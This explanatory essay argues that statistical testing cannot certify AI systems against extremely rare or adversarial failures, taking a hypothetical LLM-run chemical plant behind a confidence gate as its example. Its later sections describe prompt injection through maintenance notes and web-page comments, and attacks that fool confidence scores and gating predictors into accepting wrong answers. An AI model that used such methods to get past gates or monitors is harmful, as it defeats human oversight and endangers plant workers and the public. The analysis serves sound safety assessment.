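# Why statistical testing cannot certify extremely rare or adversarial AI failures

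## Acceptance gates, failure rates and certificates

Statistical testing of an AI system resembles quality control in a factory. An assessor draws a random sample of the system's outputs, has someone judge each one, and uses the number of failures to estimate how often the system will fail in future. This works well when a failure rate of a few per cent is tolerable, but poorly for failures so harmful that they must almost never happen, or that someone deliberately tries to cause.

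The problem has become practical because organisations want AI systems to act without a person checking every step. Reviewing every output limits the work to the speed of the reviewers, but without any review every mistake gets through. A common compromise is an acceptance gate, a rule that lets an output take effect without further checking if its predicted chance of success is above a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a person. The prediction comes from a success predictor, a model or score that estimates whether the output will be correct or safe.

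In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) built a gate of this sort for a small language model that answers questions, mostly about short passages of text. Their predictor is a linear classifier applied to the model's internal state. Without the gate, the model answered 81% of the questions correctly. The gate accepted 62.1% of all answers when the threshold was set so that 95% of accepted answers were correct, and 38.2% when it was set for 97%. They suggest the same design could gate for safety if safety judgements replaced the correctness grades.

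### A gate in an industrial plant

For example, an AI agent might supervise a chemical plant. Every few minutes it reads sensor values, alarms and operators' notes, and proposes a command, such as a new target purity for a distillation column. A success predictor scores the proposal. If the score is above a set threshold, the control system executes the command without human review.

The example is hypothetical, but most of its parts exist. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a large language model (LLM) write setpoints for a simulated column every five minutes. Setpoints are the target values for a plant's ordinary controllers. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes recovery actions after a fault and a validator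 that accepts or rejects each one before any actuator moves. The automation company Yokogawa (2025) has put AI agents in direct, autonomous control of acid gas removal at a working plant, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Those agents were trained by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning, and operate alongside the plant's existing safety functions.

Rosenthal's gate and the validator of Vyas and colleagues check proposals against explicit rules or a simulation. The gate in the example relies on a learned score, so most of the evidence for it has to come from testing. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in several countries are wary of such arrangements. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), they advise that LLMs should almost certainly not make safety decisions in industrial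 control, and warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### What a certificate guarantees

A label is a trusted judgement of whether a particular output was a failure. Plant commands are hard to label because, as Rosenthal notes, a pair of setpoints can look reasonable and still be unsafe a few cycles later. Rosenthal's gate therefore copies the state of the simulated plant, runs it forward thirty minutes under the proposed setpoints and tests the result against nine constraints. It corrected 318 actively harmful proposals in the evaluation. An engineer labelling commands for the example plant would need a similar check, and each label would be only as trustworthy as the simulator.

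The failure rate is the probability that an accepted output is a failure when inputs come from a stated distribution. Usually the relevant one is the operational distribution, meaning the mix of feedstocks, weather, faults and notes that the plant meets in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) has a convenient notation for this. An input X and the model's own randomness ξ together determine an output, and an indicator E equals 1 if that output is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is then

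r = P(E = 1 | the gate accepts the output).

Outputs that the gate sends to a person do not count towards r. An operator with a good predictor can lower r by raising the threshold, but more outputs will then need human review.

An assessor cannot observe r directly, only the fraction of failures in a sample of labelled outputs, which may be lower than r by chance. For one of the weaker predictors that Alves and Vermeersch tried, a threshold chosen to give 97% accuracy gave 94.2% on held-out answers, so the error rate was nearly double the intended one. They state that they offer no finite-sample bound. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) chose thresholds whose observed error rate on 200 synthetic examples was at most 5%. On fresh data, the error rate exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were overall.

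A certificate is meant to close this gap by stating, with a chosen confidence, that the failure rate is below a given number. The confidence level describes the procedure, so at 95%, an assessor who repeated it many times with fresh samples would issue a false certificate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular plant has a 95% chance of being safe.

The usual tool for yes-or-no failures is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which takes the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the observed count. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies it to a gate on the verdicts of an LLM that grades other models' answers, where the observed error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested. Zhou and Wang also saw no overruns with it in their synthetic trials. However, at the 5% budget, the certified gate accepted less than 1% of inputs on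 average, because 200 labels were seldom enough to show that the error rate was within budget.

Bounds of this type are distribution-free and finite-sample, meaning that they hold for any input distribution and for the actual number of labels in hand. They require the labelled inputs and the future inputs to arise in the same way. The simplest version of this condition is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) sampling, in which every input is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition that includes the i.i.d. case. *MultiRisk* (2025) informally defines it as the data points being equally likely to come in any order.

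The example plant could easily violate both. Readings five minutes apart resemble each other, so a week's 2,016 consecutive commands amount to far fewer independent tests. Sampling at random from a long log helps with that, but the log may not include next year's feedstock. Zhou and Wang simulated such a change by calibrating on three groups of synthetic data and testing on three others. Certified thresholds should have exceeded their budgets in at most 10% of trials, but did so in 9% to 30%. When calibration and testing used the same groups, they did so in 1% or less. The mathematics of the bound was sound in both cases, but testing on different groups violated its premise.

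### Three questions about failure

"Can this agent overpressure the column?" has at least three readings, and people often answer one of them with evidence about another.

It may be a question about how often random inputs lead to failure. That is the failure rate, and certificates bound it.

It may instead concern a single situation. Language models normally choose each word at random from a predicted distribution, so identical readings and notes can produce a safe command 9,999 times and a dangerous one once. An input's elicitation probability is the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour when its output for that input is sampled. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with safety training. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests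 when it always took its most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

The question may instead be whether the failure set, the set of inputs on which the system fails, is empty. A single failing input, however unlikely, makes it non-empty.

For a gate that decides from the input alone, the failure rate is the average of the elicitation probabilities over the inputs it accepts, so it doesn't show how failures are spread across those inputs. Suppose two plants both have a failure rate of one in a million. In plant A, every input fails once in a million samples. In plant B, one input in a million fails every time and the rest never do. Random testing with a fresh input each time cannot distinguish them, but the difference matters to an attacker. Anyone who finds the bad input in plant B can cause the failure at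 will, whereas no input in plant A is more likely to fail than any other, so the attacker can only keep trying.

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present *Lumos*, a programming language for specifying and certifying the behaviour of language models. They argue that isolated failures are inevitable in such immense input spaces, so practical certification must be statistical. This is a fair reason not to expect a model with no failures, but it also means that their certificates concern how often a model fails, not whether any failure exists. The same is true of their tests with hostile prompts. They found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under what they call adversarial prompt distributions. That figure applies to attacks drawn at random from a distribution the assessors specified, and a real attacker may have a better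 prompt.

### Deriving a target rate from stakes and volume

How low the failure rate must be depends on how many outputs the gate accepts and how often its owner could tolerate the failure. If the gate accepts N outputs a day and the owner would tolerate one failure every T days, the target is

r = 1 / (N × T).

An agent that issues a command every five minutes produces 288 a day. A vendor running the same agent on about 3,500 columns would reach a million commands a day.

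| Tolerated frequency | One column, 288 accepted outputs a day | Fleet, 1 million accepted outputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Once a year | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Once in a thousand years | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² |

A failure rate of one in a million means about one failure a day across the fleet. Angell and colleagues make the same calculation for a chatbot with a million queries. One is the average; the chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%, and some days have two or more. If society would tolerate a catastrophe once in a thousand years, its rate must be no higher than about 3 in 10¹². That limit is not overly cautious, since it still leaves about a 1% chance of the catastrophe during ten years of service.

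Aviation already counts failures over the whole fleet. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular on the safety of airliner systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, defines the average probability of a failure per flight hour as the number of occurrences predicted over the operating life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by their total hours. Aviation also divides the budget among the possible causes. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together, assumes 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and arrives at one per billion hours for each. An AI gate is likewise only one of the things that can destroy a plant, so it would get only part of the thousand-year budget.

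A gate that is adequate for ordinary errors can be useless as evidence about catastrophic ones. Alves and Vermeersch base the accuracy target on the severity of a mistake, so the target is stricter for an entry in a patient record than for a support ticket label. Suppose the fleet has a certificate for a failure rate of 1%. That allows 10,000 failures a day, which may be acceptable if each is a slightly wrong purity target that the next command corrects. The certificate also covers catastrophes, but it establishes only that they make up less than 1% of accepted commands. The thousand-year target is nearly four billion times stricter. There is also little reason to trust the predictor's ranking at that extreme, because if it was trained on everyday mistakes, its training data may include no catastrophic ones.

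### Accidental and adversarial failures

The failures discussed so far have been accidents. For example, a sensor drifts, or an unusual feed arrives during a cold spell, and the agent proposes something dangerous. Such events can be extremely rare, but they have a frequency, so a large enough random sample would eventually contain them.

An adversarial input is one that somebody selected or built because it makes the system fail. In the example plant, it could be a sentence in a maintenance note, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Vyas and colleagues regard it as a credible threat once an LLM reads plant text. CISA lists it under cybersecurity risks, separately from model drift and from unreliability. The FAA similarly excludes sabotage and other intentional acts from its definition of an external event, which includes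 gusts, icing, lightning and bird strikes.

The separation is justified because the frequency of icing does not depend on where an aircraft is weak, whereas an attacker looks for weaknesses to exploit. A sentence that causes a failure might have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ under the operational distribution, too low to add measurably to the failure rate, but an attacker can still choose to write it.

There are two main arguments against relying on a certificate for catastrophic failures. First, the number of labels required grows in inverse proportion to the target failure rate. Certifying a rate below one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million labels, even if none of them shows a failure. Second, no number of labels from the operational distribution gives useful protection against an input chosen by an attacker, who does not have to draw from that distribution.

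## Computing how many labels a target rate needs

The figure of three million labels comes from the zero-failure test, the simplest test an assessor can run. The certificate is granted only if a random sample of accepted outputs contains no failures.

### The zero-failure test

Let p be the target failure rate, n the number of labels, and α the risk of a false certificate that the assessor will tolerate, usually 5% or 1%. Suppose the system is bad, meaning that its true failure rate is p or higher. Each accepted output is then clean with probability at most 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all n are clean with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor therefore needs an n large enough that

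(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p when p is small, gives

n ≈ ln(1/α) / p.

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is 2.996, so after n clean labels the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The Clopper–Pearson bound described earlier extends this to samples that contain failures. Its exact value for k failures in n labels is the failure rate at which a sample of that size would show k or fewer failures with probability α. With k = 0 it reduces to 1 − α^(1/n). *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses this form for false alarms by detectors of AI-written text, where 2,995 clean cases are the fewest that bring the bound below one in a thousand. For larger k and rare failures, the assessor can solve

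e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + … + λᵏ/k!) = α

and divide the solution λ by p. At 95% confidence λ is 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one and 6.30 for two.

| Target rate | No failures, 95% | No failures, 99% | One failure, 95% | Two failures, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 473 | 628 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
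| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

A modest target rate requires few labels. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates policies trained by reinforcement learning, needs 45 test episodes to certify a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence if none fails, and 132 if three fail.

A million clean labels give only 63% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, because a system that fails at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of producing a million clean outputs.

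If an engineer needs a minute for each label, three million labels take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A single column in the example plant, at 288 commands a day, would need more than 28 years to generate the sample. The fleet of 3,500 columns would generate it in three days, but labeling it would still take 50,000 hours. For the fleet's thousand-year target of 2.7 × 10⁻¹², the test requires 1.1 trillion clean labels, which is the fleet's output over 3,000 years. Showing that any fleet fails less than once in T years takes about 3T years' worth of clean outputs from that fleet.

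Current safety benchmarks are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares eight test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited suite, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is about one in 174. Kaur still sees a use for benchmarks, since 299 prompts with no harmful answers are enough to bound the harm rate at 1% with the same confidence. For rare harms, however, Kaur argues that the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks.

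### Why a better test would not need far fewer labels

Some standard formulas give much larger numbers. Hoeffding's inequality, a common tool in machine learning theory, bounds the chance that the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 falls short of its true mean by t or more. The bound is exp(−2nt²). To certify a rate p from a clean sample, the assessor sets t = p and needs

n = ln(1/α) / (2p²),

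which is about 1.5 trillion labels for one in a million. Hoeffding's inequality uses no information about the values except their range, so it has to allow for the largest possible variance, which is that of a fair coin. An event that happens once in a million trials has a variance about 250,000 times smaller. The extra labels are the price of a loose inequality, and an assessor who uses the exact binomial calculation avoids them.

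The three million labels can't be avoided in the same way. Suppose a test can use the inputs and the success predictor's scores as well as the labels, and can also make random choices. It must accept a perfect system with probability at least 1 − β, and it must accept a system with failure rate p with probability at most α, however that system's failures are distributed.

1. A perfect system always produces a clean record, so the test must accept its clean records with probability at least 1 − β.
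2. Now take a bad system that is identical except that every output, whatever the input, has a probability p of being a failure. Its record is clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. When the bad system's record is clean, the inputs and scores in it follow the same distribution as the perfect system's. The test has nothing with which to tell them apart, so it accepts the bad system with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − β).
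4. That probability must not exceed α, and so n must be at least about ln((1 − β)/α) / p.

For a target rate of one in a million, α = 5% and β = 10%, the minimum is 2.9 million labels. A test that rejected perfect systems half the time would still need 2.3 million. With β = 0, the minimum equals the number of labels the zero-failure test needs, so no valid test that always accepts a perfect system can use fewer.

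The proof depends on the bad system in step 2, whose failures have no pattern. A method can use fewer labels only if it rules out such systems beforehand. It might assume that failures cluster where the predictor's score is low, or it might prove that part of the input space contains no failures and sample only the rest, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does. The labels cannot confirm an assumption about failures that are missing from the sample.

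Kaur reaches a related limit by asking how much a clean result should change an assessor's mind. Suppose an evaluation can use at most 100,000 independent prompts to judge whether a model's harm rate is p or half of p. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than half.

### The chance of passing

The zero-failure test protects the public from bad systems, but it also rejects many good ones. A system with true failure rate r passes with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−nr). In the test with 3.0 million labels, a system with half the target failure rate, 5 in 10⁷, passes only 22% of the time. A system with a tenth of the target rate passes 74% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, a system needs a true rate near 3.5 in 10⁸, about 1/28 of the target.

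*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for acceptance gates. It calls the chance of obtaining a certificate the certificate's availability, and shows how to compute it exactly for tests that allow some failures. The assessor first finds the most failures that keep the Clopper–Pearson bound within the target. The availability is then the binomial probability that a system with the true rate r produces at most that many failures.

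The number of labels needed rises quickly as the true error rate approaches the target. In their examples, a gate with an error target of 10% must be certified for 50 groups of inputs at once, with an 80% chance of success for each group. Each group needs 450 labels if the true error rate is 5% and 13,407 if it is 9%.

The same calculation applies to rare failures. To give the system with a rate of 5 in 10⁷ a 90% chance of passing, the assessor could allow up to 17 failures in a sample of about 25.5 million. This test has the same 5% risk of a false certificate as the zero-failure test but needs more than eight times as many labels. A regulator would also probably not accept 17 recorded catastrophes, even simulated ones, as grounds for approval.

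The assessor must choose the sample size and the permitted number of failures before seeing any results. Otherwise, a vendor who fails the test could keep trying until a lucky sample comes up. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) uses the same binomial bound to certify how often a fine-tuning procedure produces a bad model. It points out that the error levels of successive verdicts add up, and advises dividing the permitted error among the planned attempts in advance. With two attempts to certify a failure rate of one in a million, each would run at 97.5% confidence and need 3.7 million clean labels.

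### Thresholds, groups and imperfect labels

An assessor usually chooses among several gates. Suppose there are 100 candidate thresholds, and the assessor uses the labelled sample to pick one that passes. If every candidate is bad, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes can be much higher. The usual remedy is a union bound, or Bonferroni correction, which tests each candidate at α/100. Since ln(100/0.05) is about 7.6, the requirement rises to about 7.6 million clean labels among the outputs the chosen threshold accepts.

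Priye and colleagues use a method that needs fewer labels within each group. The assessor fixes an order for the thresholds in advance, starting with a strict one, tests each at the full error level and stops at the first that fails. The procedure can grant a false certificate only if the first bad threshold in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Testing in this order requires no extra labels, although the assessor may stop before reaching a threshold that would have passed.

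Certifying each kind of output separately takes many more labels, because each kind needs its own sample. If the plant's owner wanted a certificate for each of 50 types of command, all valid together at 95% confidence, each type would need 6.9 million clean labels, or about 345 million in total.

Dependence between outputs also raises the number. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, in which the information in a sample shrinks by a factor of

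1 + (m − 1) × ρ

when the items come in clusters of size m with correlation ρ inside each cluster. For clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 the factor is 3.4, so the zero-failure test would need roughly 10 million commands instead of 3.0 million. Kaur describes this substitution as a first approximation and recommends a model of the correlation itself for the final bound.

Labelling errors limit how low a failure rate can be certified, however many labels are collected. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, therefore requires perfect failure detection for the test. If labellers always miss one kind of failure, a clean record is no evidence about how often it occurs. If they wrongly flag one good output in a million, even a perfect system has only a 5% chance of passing the 3.0-million-label test.

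### Lessons from safety-critical software

Aircraft and nuclear engineers faced this calculation decades ago. Because civil aviation requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* whether anyone could know that complex software had met such a target.

They imagined a program that fails at an unknown constant rate of λ per hour, so that it survives a further t hours with probability e^(−λt). Their observer begins in ignorance and treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival probability over this density gives

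P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t + t₀).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have the same chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, it must first run without failure for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. For the fleet, the formula gives an even chance of a failure in the three days after a clean test of three million commands. This is consistent with the certificate, which allows the fleet about one failure a day.

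In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined life testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In life testing, engineers run copies of a system under operating conditions and record when they fail. The paper considers failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so the expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

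Littlewood and Strigini also found no solution in reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening intervals between failures as programmers fix bugs. For one experimental program, the fitted trend implied that programmers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program met the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing finds the bugs that cause the most frequent failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

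Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs 16 days of testing to meet the ten-hour target. By the same formula, an agent that acts every five minutes would need about 380 years on one machine. Today an assessor could spread that work over thousands of machines, so the exception matters more than it did in 1993. However, Butler and Finelli warned that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

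Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in a 2011 article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They accepted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment and the means of judging correctness can be trusted. In the example plant, the simulator would serve as both. They also rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show. That limit depends on the system, the budget and the evidence available.

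### Whether prior knowledge lowers the cost

Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer is easy to criticize because real assessors know how engineers built a system and how similar systems have performed. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge, so an assessor who starts with good reasons for confidence should need fewer labels.

This is mathematically correct, but the initial confidence has to be very strong. Littlewood and Strigini looked for initial beliefs that would make 10³ hours of passed testing sufficient for a program that needs a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours. In one example, the observer had to believe before testing that the program had a 46% chance of surviving 10⁶ hours. The test raised that to 50%.

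Few people can specify a full probability distribution over failure rates. An assessor may only be able to say "I am 99% sure that the rate is below this value." *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) showed how to reason from a single statement of this kind. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior distribution that agrees with the statement and uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion.

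Suppose the assessor is confident to degree 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y. Before any testing, the worst prior puts probability 1 − x on a rate of exactly y and the remaining x on certain failure. The chance that the next output fails could then be as high as

x + y − xy.

The doubt x dominates this sum. An assessor who sets y at one in ten thousand must be 99.91% sure of that figure to bring the sum down to one in a thousand.

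Clean test results quickly lower the worst-case chance of failure, because they rule out the highest failure rates. Bishop and colleagues describe an expert who is 99% sure that the failure rate is below 0.0005. The worst-case chance of failure is 0.0105 before testing and 0.00057 after only 50 clean results. The same formula applies to a gate whose next accepted output should fail with probability at most one in a million. Someone who starts with a uniform prior over all rates needs about a million clean labels to support this claim, which is weaker than a 95% certificate. An assessor who already has some confidence that the rate is at most 5 in 10⁷ needs fewer.

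| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 5 in 10⁷ | Clean labels needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 557,000 |
| 90% | 79,000 |
| 99% | 7,400 |

The saving is large, but most of the assurance in the last row comes from the prior. A system that fails once in 100,000 outputs, ten times the target rate, would pass 7,400 checks without a failure 93% of the time. The labels can therefore rule out only very bad systems, and the assessor has to rely on an earlier opinion to rule out the merely bad ones. No amount of testing without failures can take the bound below y, because the worst prior places no probability there.

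With weaker beliefs, the conservative method can require more trials than ordinary testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, examined several claims that need 4,602 clean trials under a uniform prior. When they kept only that prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rate and assumed the worst within each range, the same claims needed between 39,000 and 52,000 clean trials. With some choices of range, no run of successes after a single failure would be enough. The method can also produce dangerously optimistic conclusions if logs do not distinguish missed dangers from false alarms, as the same two researchers found in a 2026 study of driverless cars, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in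 *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, turned to conservative inference because road testing alone would require an infeasible mileage.

So the Bayesian reply works only if something other than the labels justifies the prior. The record of earlier systems is one possibility. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, an observer who initially knew nothing about the method should expect the next use to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To be 99% confident, the assessor needs 98 previous systems that have already been shown to meet the target, and the new system must closely resemble them.

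For AI systems, that resemblance is doubtful. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model 59 times to recognise false answers to questions, and every run reached the required accuracy. When they applied the same procedure to dialogue, 20 of 29 runs fell short. They were measuring ordinary accuracy rather than catastrophic failures, but a record of success that doesn't carry over between related tasks is weak support for a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

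Bishop and colleagues suggest that experts may find it easier to defend a belief that a system has no faults. Experts might reasonably assign a substantial probability of perfection to a program with a very simple function, a simple design and some formal verification. Long failure-free testing would then raise that probability, and the bound could fall below y. Bishop and colleagues contrast this with the claim that a system is too complex to be correct but will fail extremely rarely, which needs quite different evidence that is harder to find. A language model that writes plant commands is that kind of complex system. A short program that rejects any setpoint outside fixed limits could be simple enough to justify a strong prior of perfection, but that would not justify an equally strong prior for the agent whose commands it checks.

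## Checking whether the certificate survives chosen inputs

All the calculations so far, Bayesian or not, assume that the labelled inputs and the future inputs arise in the same way. An attacker deliberately violates this assumption. The damage depends on how freely the attacker can choose inputs, and for some attackers a short formula gives an upper limit on the damage.

### How much a change of inputs can raise the failure rate

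Let D be the distribution of the accepted inputs that the assessor labels, and Q the distribution of the inputs that the gate accepts in use. The system itself stays the same, so each input x keeps its elicitation probability e(x), the chance that the output for it is a failure. The two failure rates are

r_D = Σ D(x) e(x) and r_Q = Σ Q(x) e(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term of the second sum by D(x) gives

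r_Q = Σ [Q(x)/D(x)] × D(x) e(x) ≤ M × r_D,

where M is the largest value of the density ratio Q(x)/D(x). In words, if no input becomes more than M times as common, failures cannot become more than M times as common either.

Suppose cold-weather readings make up 1% of the labelled sample from the example plant but 20% of next winter's inputs, and nothing else changes. M is then 20, and a certificate for one in a million becomes a guarantee of one in 50,000. The bound is exact if every failure happens in cold weather. To guarantee one in a million for the winter, the assessor would have to certify one in 20 million on the old mix, which takes 60 million clean labels. If the winter inputs also include a feedstock that was absent from the sample, D(x) is zero for those inputs and the formula gives no bound.

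Zhou and Wang traced the overruns in their experiments to this kind of reweighting. In one test, they calibrated a detector of AI-generated images on pictures from four image generators, then ran it on pictures from three others. Pictures from three of the seven generators were especially hard to detect. The certified threshold never overran its 20% error budget when at most one of the new generators was a hard one. It overran in 21% of runs with two hard generators and in every run with all three.

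### Attackers who pick and attackers who search

Suppose a weak attacker can only choose from k independent draws from D, and submits the one most likely to cause a failure. An input x can reach the gate only if it is among the k draws, which has probability at most k × D(x). So M is at most k, whatever rule the attacker uses to choose. With k = 1,000, a certified failure rate of one in a million becomes at most one in a thousand.

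A contractor is roughly in this position if they have a copy of the agent and 1,000 genuine maintenance notes, any of which could plausibly be filed tonight. If they could choose every input to a single column, the limit would rise from one failure in 9.5 years to one every 3.5 days.

| How the inputs arise | M | Limit on the failure rate | Clean labels needed to keep the limit at 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
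| As in the labelled sample | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million |
| Colder winter | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 60 million |
| Best of 1,000 draws | 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 3.0 billion |
| Best of a million draws | 10⁶ | none | 3.0 trillion |
| Search that finds one input of probability 10⁻¹² | 10¹² | none | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row is for an attacker who can search for the only input that fails, which has probability 10⁻¹² under D. A test with three million labels has about a three in a million chance of including that input, so the system will almost certainly get its certificate, and the certificate will be correct. But the system will still fail 100% of the time for anyone who submits only that input.

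Rarity protects the plant from an attacker who guesses at random, since finding the input would take about 10¹² draws. But attackers seldom need to guess. They can start from a note that almost works, change a few words, keep the changes that help and repeat, or let a program do this. The number of steps depends on how much each attempt helps the attacker choose the next one, and not directly on the input's probability under D.

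### When the attacker also targets the success predictor

The gate seems to make the attacker's task harder, because the input must produce a dangerous command and also score above the threshold. Against accidents the second requirement is valuable. If the predictor catches 99 of every 100 dangerous commands, the failure rate falls by a factor of 100. That factor is an average over ordinary failures, though, and an attacker can concentrate on the remaining 1%. With s(x) for the predictor's score and τ for the threshold, the attacker's problem is to

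maximise e(x) subject to s(x) > τ.

In the example plant, a note reading "Engineering has verified the new pressure limit" could both lead the agent to propose an unsafe setpoint and make the proposal look well supported. A predictor that uses the agent's internal state is especially vulnerable, because whatever misleads the agent also changes that state.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this with text alone in *Too Fast to Doubt?*. They tested four fast decision models, which choose an action and return a probability for it without writing out their reasoning. Each of the 1,440 synthetic web pages posed a small calculation, and the attacker could change only a comment on the page. One version of the comment stated a false result as "verified", and another gave a false meaning for one of the numbers or symbols. The models answered 91.0% of the clean pages correctly, but at least one of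 the two comments led them to choose the attacker's intended action on 81.2% of pages, averaged over the models.

The models' confidence scores did little to reveal their errors. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 2.6% on clean pages, 36.7% with false results and 36.1% with false meanings. For Jev 1.13, false results cut accuracy from 94.8% to 36.8%, while mean confidence fell only from 93.0% to 83.4%. Of the answers that this attack turned from right to wrong, 75% still had a confidence of at least 0.8, so a gate at that threshold would have accepted them. Raising the threshold did not reliably remove the errors, and sometimes it increased the error rate among the accepted answers. The newer Jev 1.14 largely withstood false results, with a calibration error of 6.9%, but its calibration error was 52.8% with false meanings.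 *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), an earlier study of the confidence that language models state in words, also found that GPT-4's calibration error rose under attack in most cases.

Li and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 96 poisoned pages, telling both to weigh outside claims against the records. The fast decision version answered 38.5% correctly. The version that could reason first, using fewer than 30 tokens on average, answered 95.8% correctly and took 1.94 seconds instead of 0.29. A plant agent that acts every five minutes has ample time for this. However, the researchers fixed the comments before running any model, so the test doesn't show whether reasoning would help as much against someone who rewrites them after each failure.

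*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which attacked only the confidence scores of four models that answer questions about pictures. The attack made small changes to the images to lower the score on correct answers and raise it on wrong ones, and the answers had to stay the same. Before the attack, a typical score ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. Under attack, the figure was 9% or lower.

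They then simulated a gate that reads the model's internal state, as the predictor of Alves and Vermeersch does. On clean images, its threshold let through 10% of wrong answers. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. When they aimed the attack directly at the gate, the accepted answers were less accurate than the full set of answers, in all twelve combinations of model and question set.

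Neither of two obvious repairs worked well. Training the predictor on attacked images made its rankings more accurate under attack but less accurate on clean images. On one question set, the heaviest such training raised the share of correctly ranked pairs under attack from 6% to 39%, still worse than chance, and lowered it on clean images from 87% to 63%. The other repair was to have an independent model judge the answers. It ranked 66% of pairs correctly on clean images and 57% under attack when the attacker had no access to it. This fell to 48% when the attacker could query its scores and 29% when the attacker could compute its gradients, which show how each pixel affects the score.

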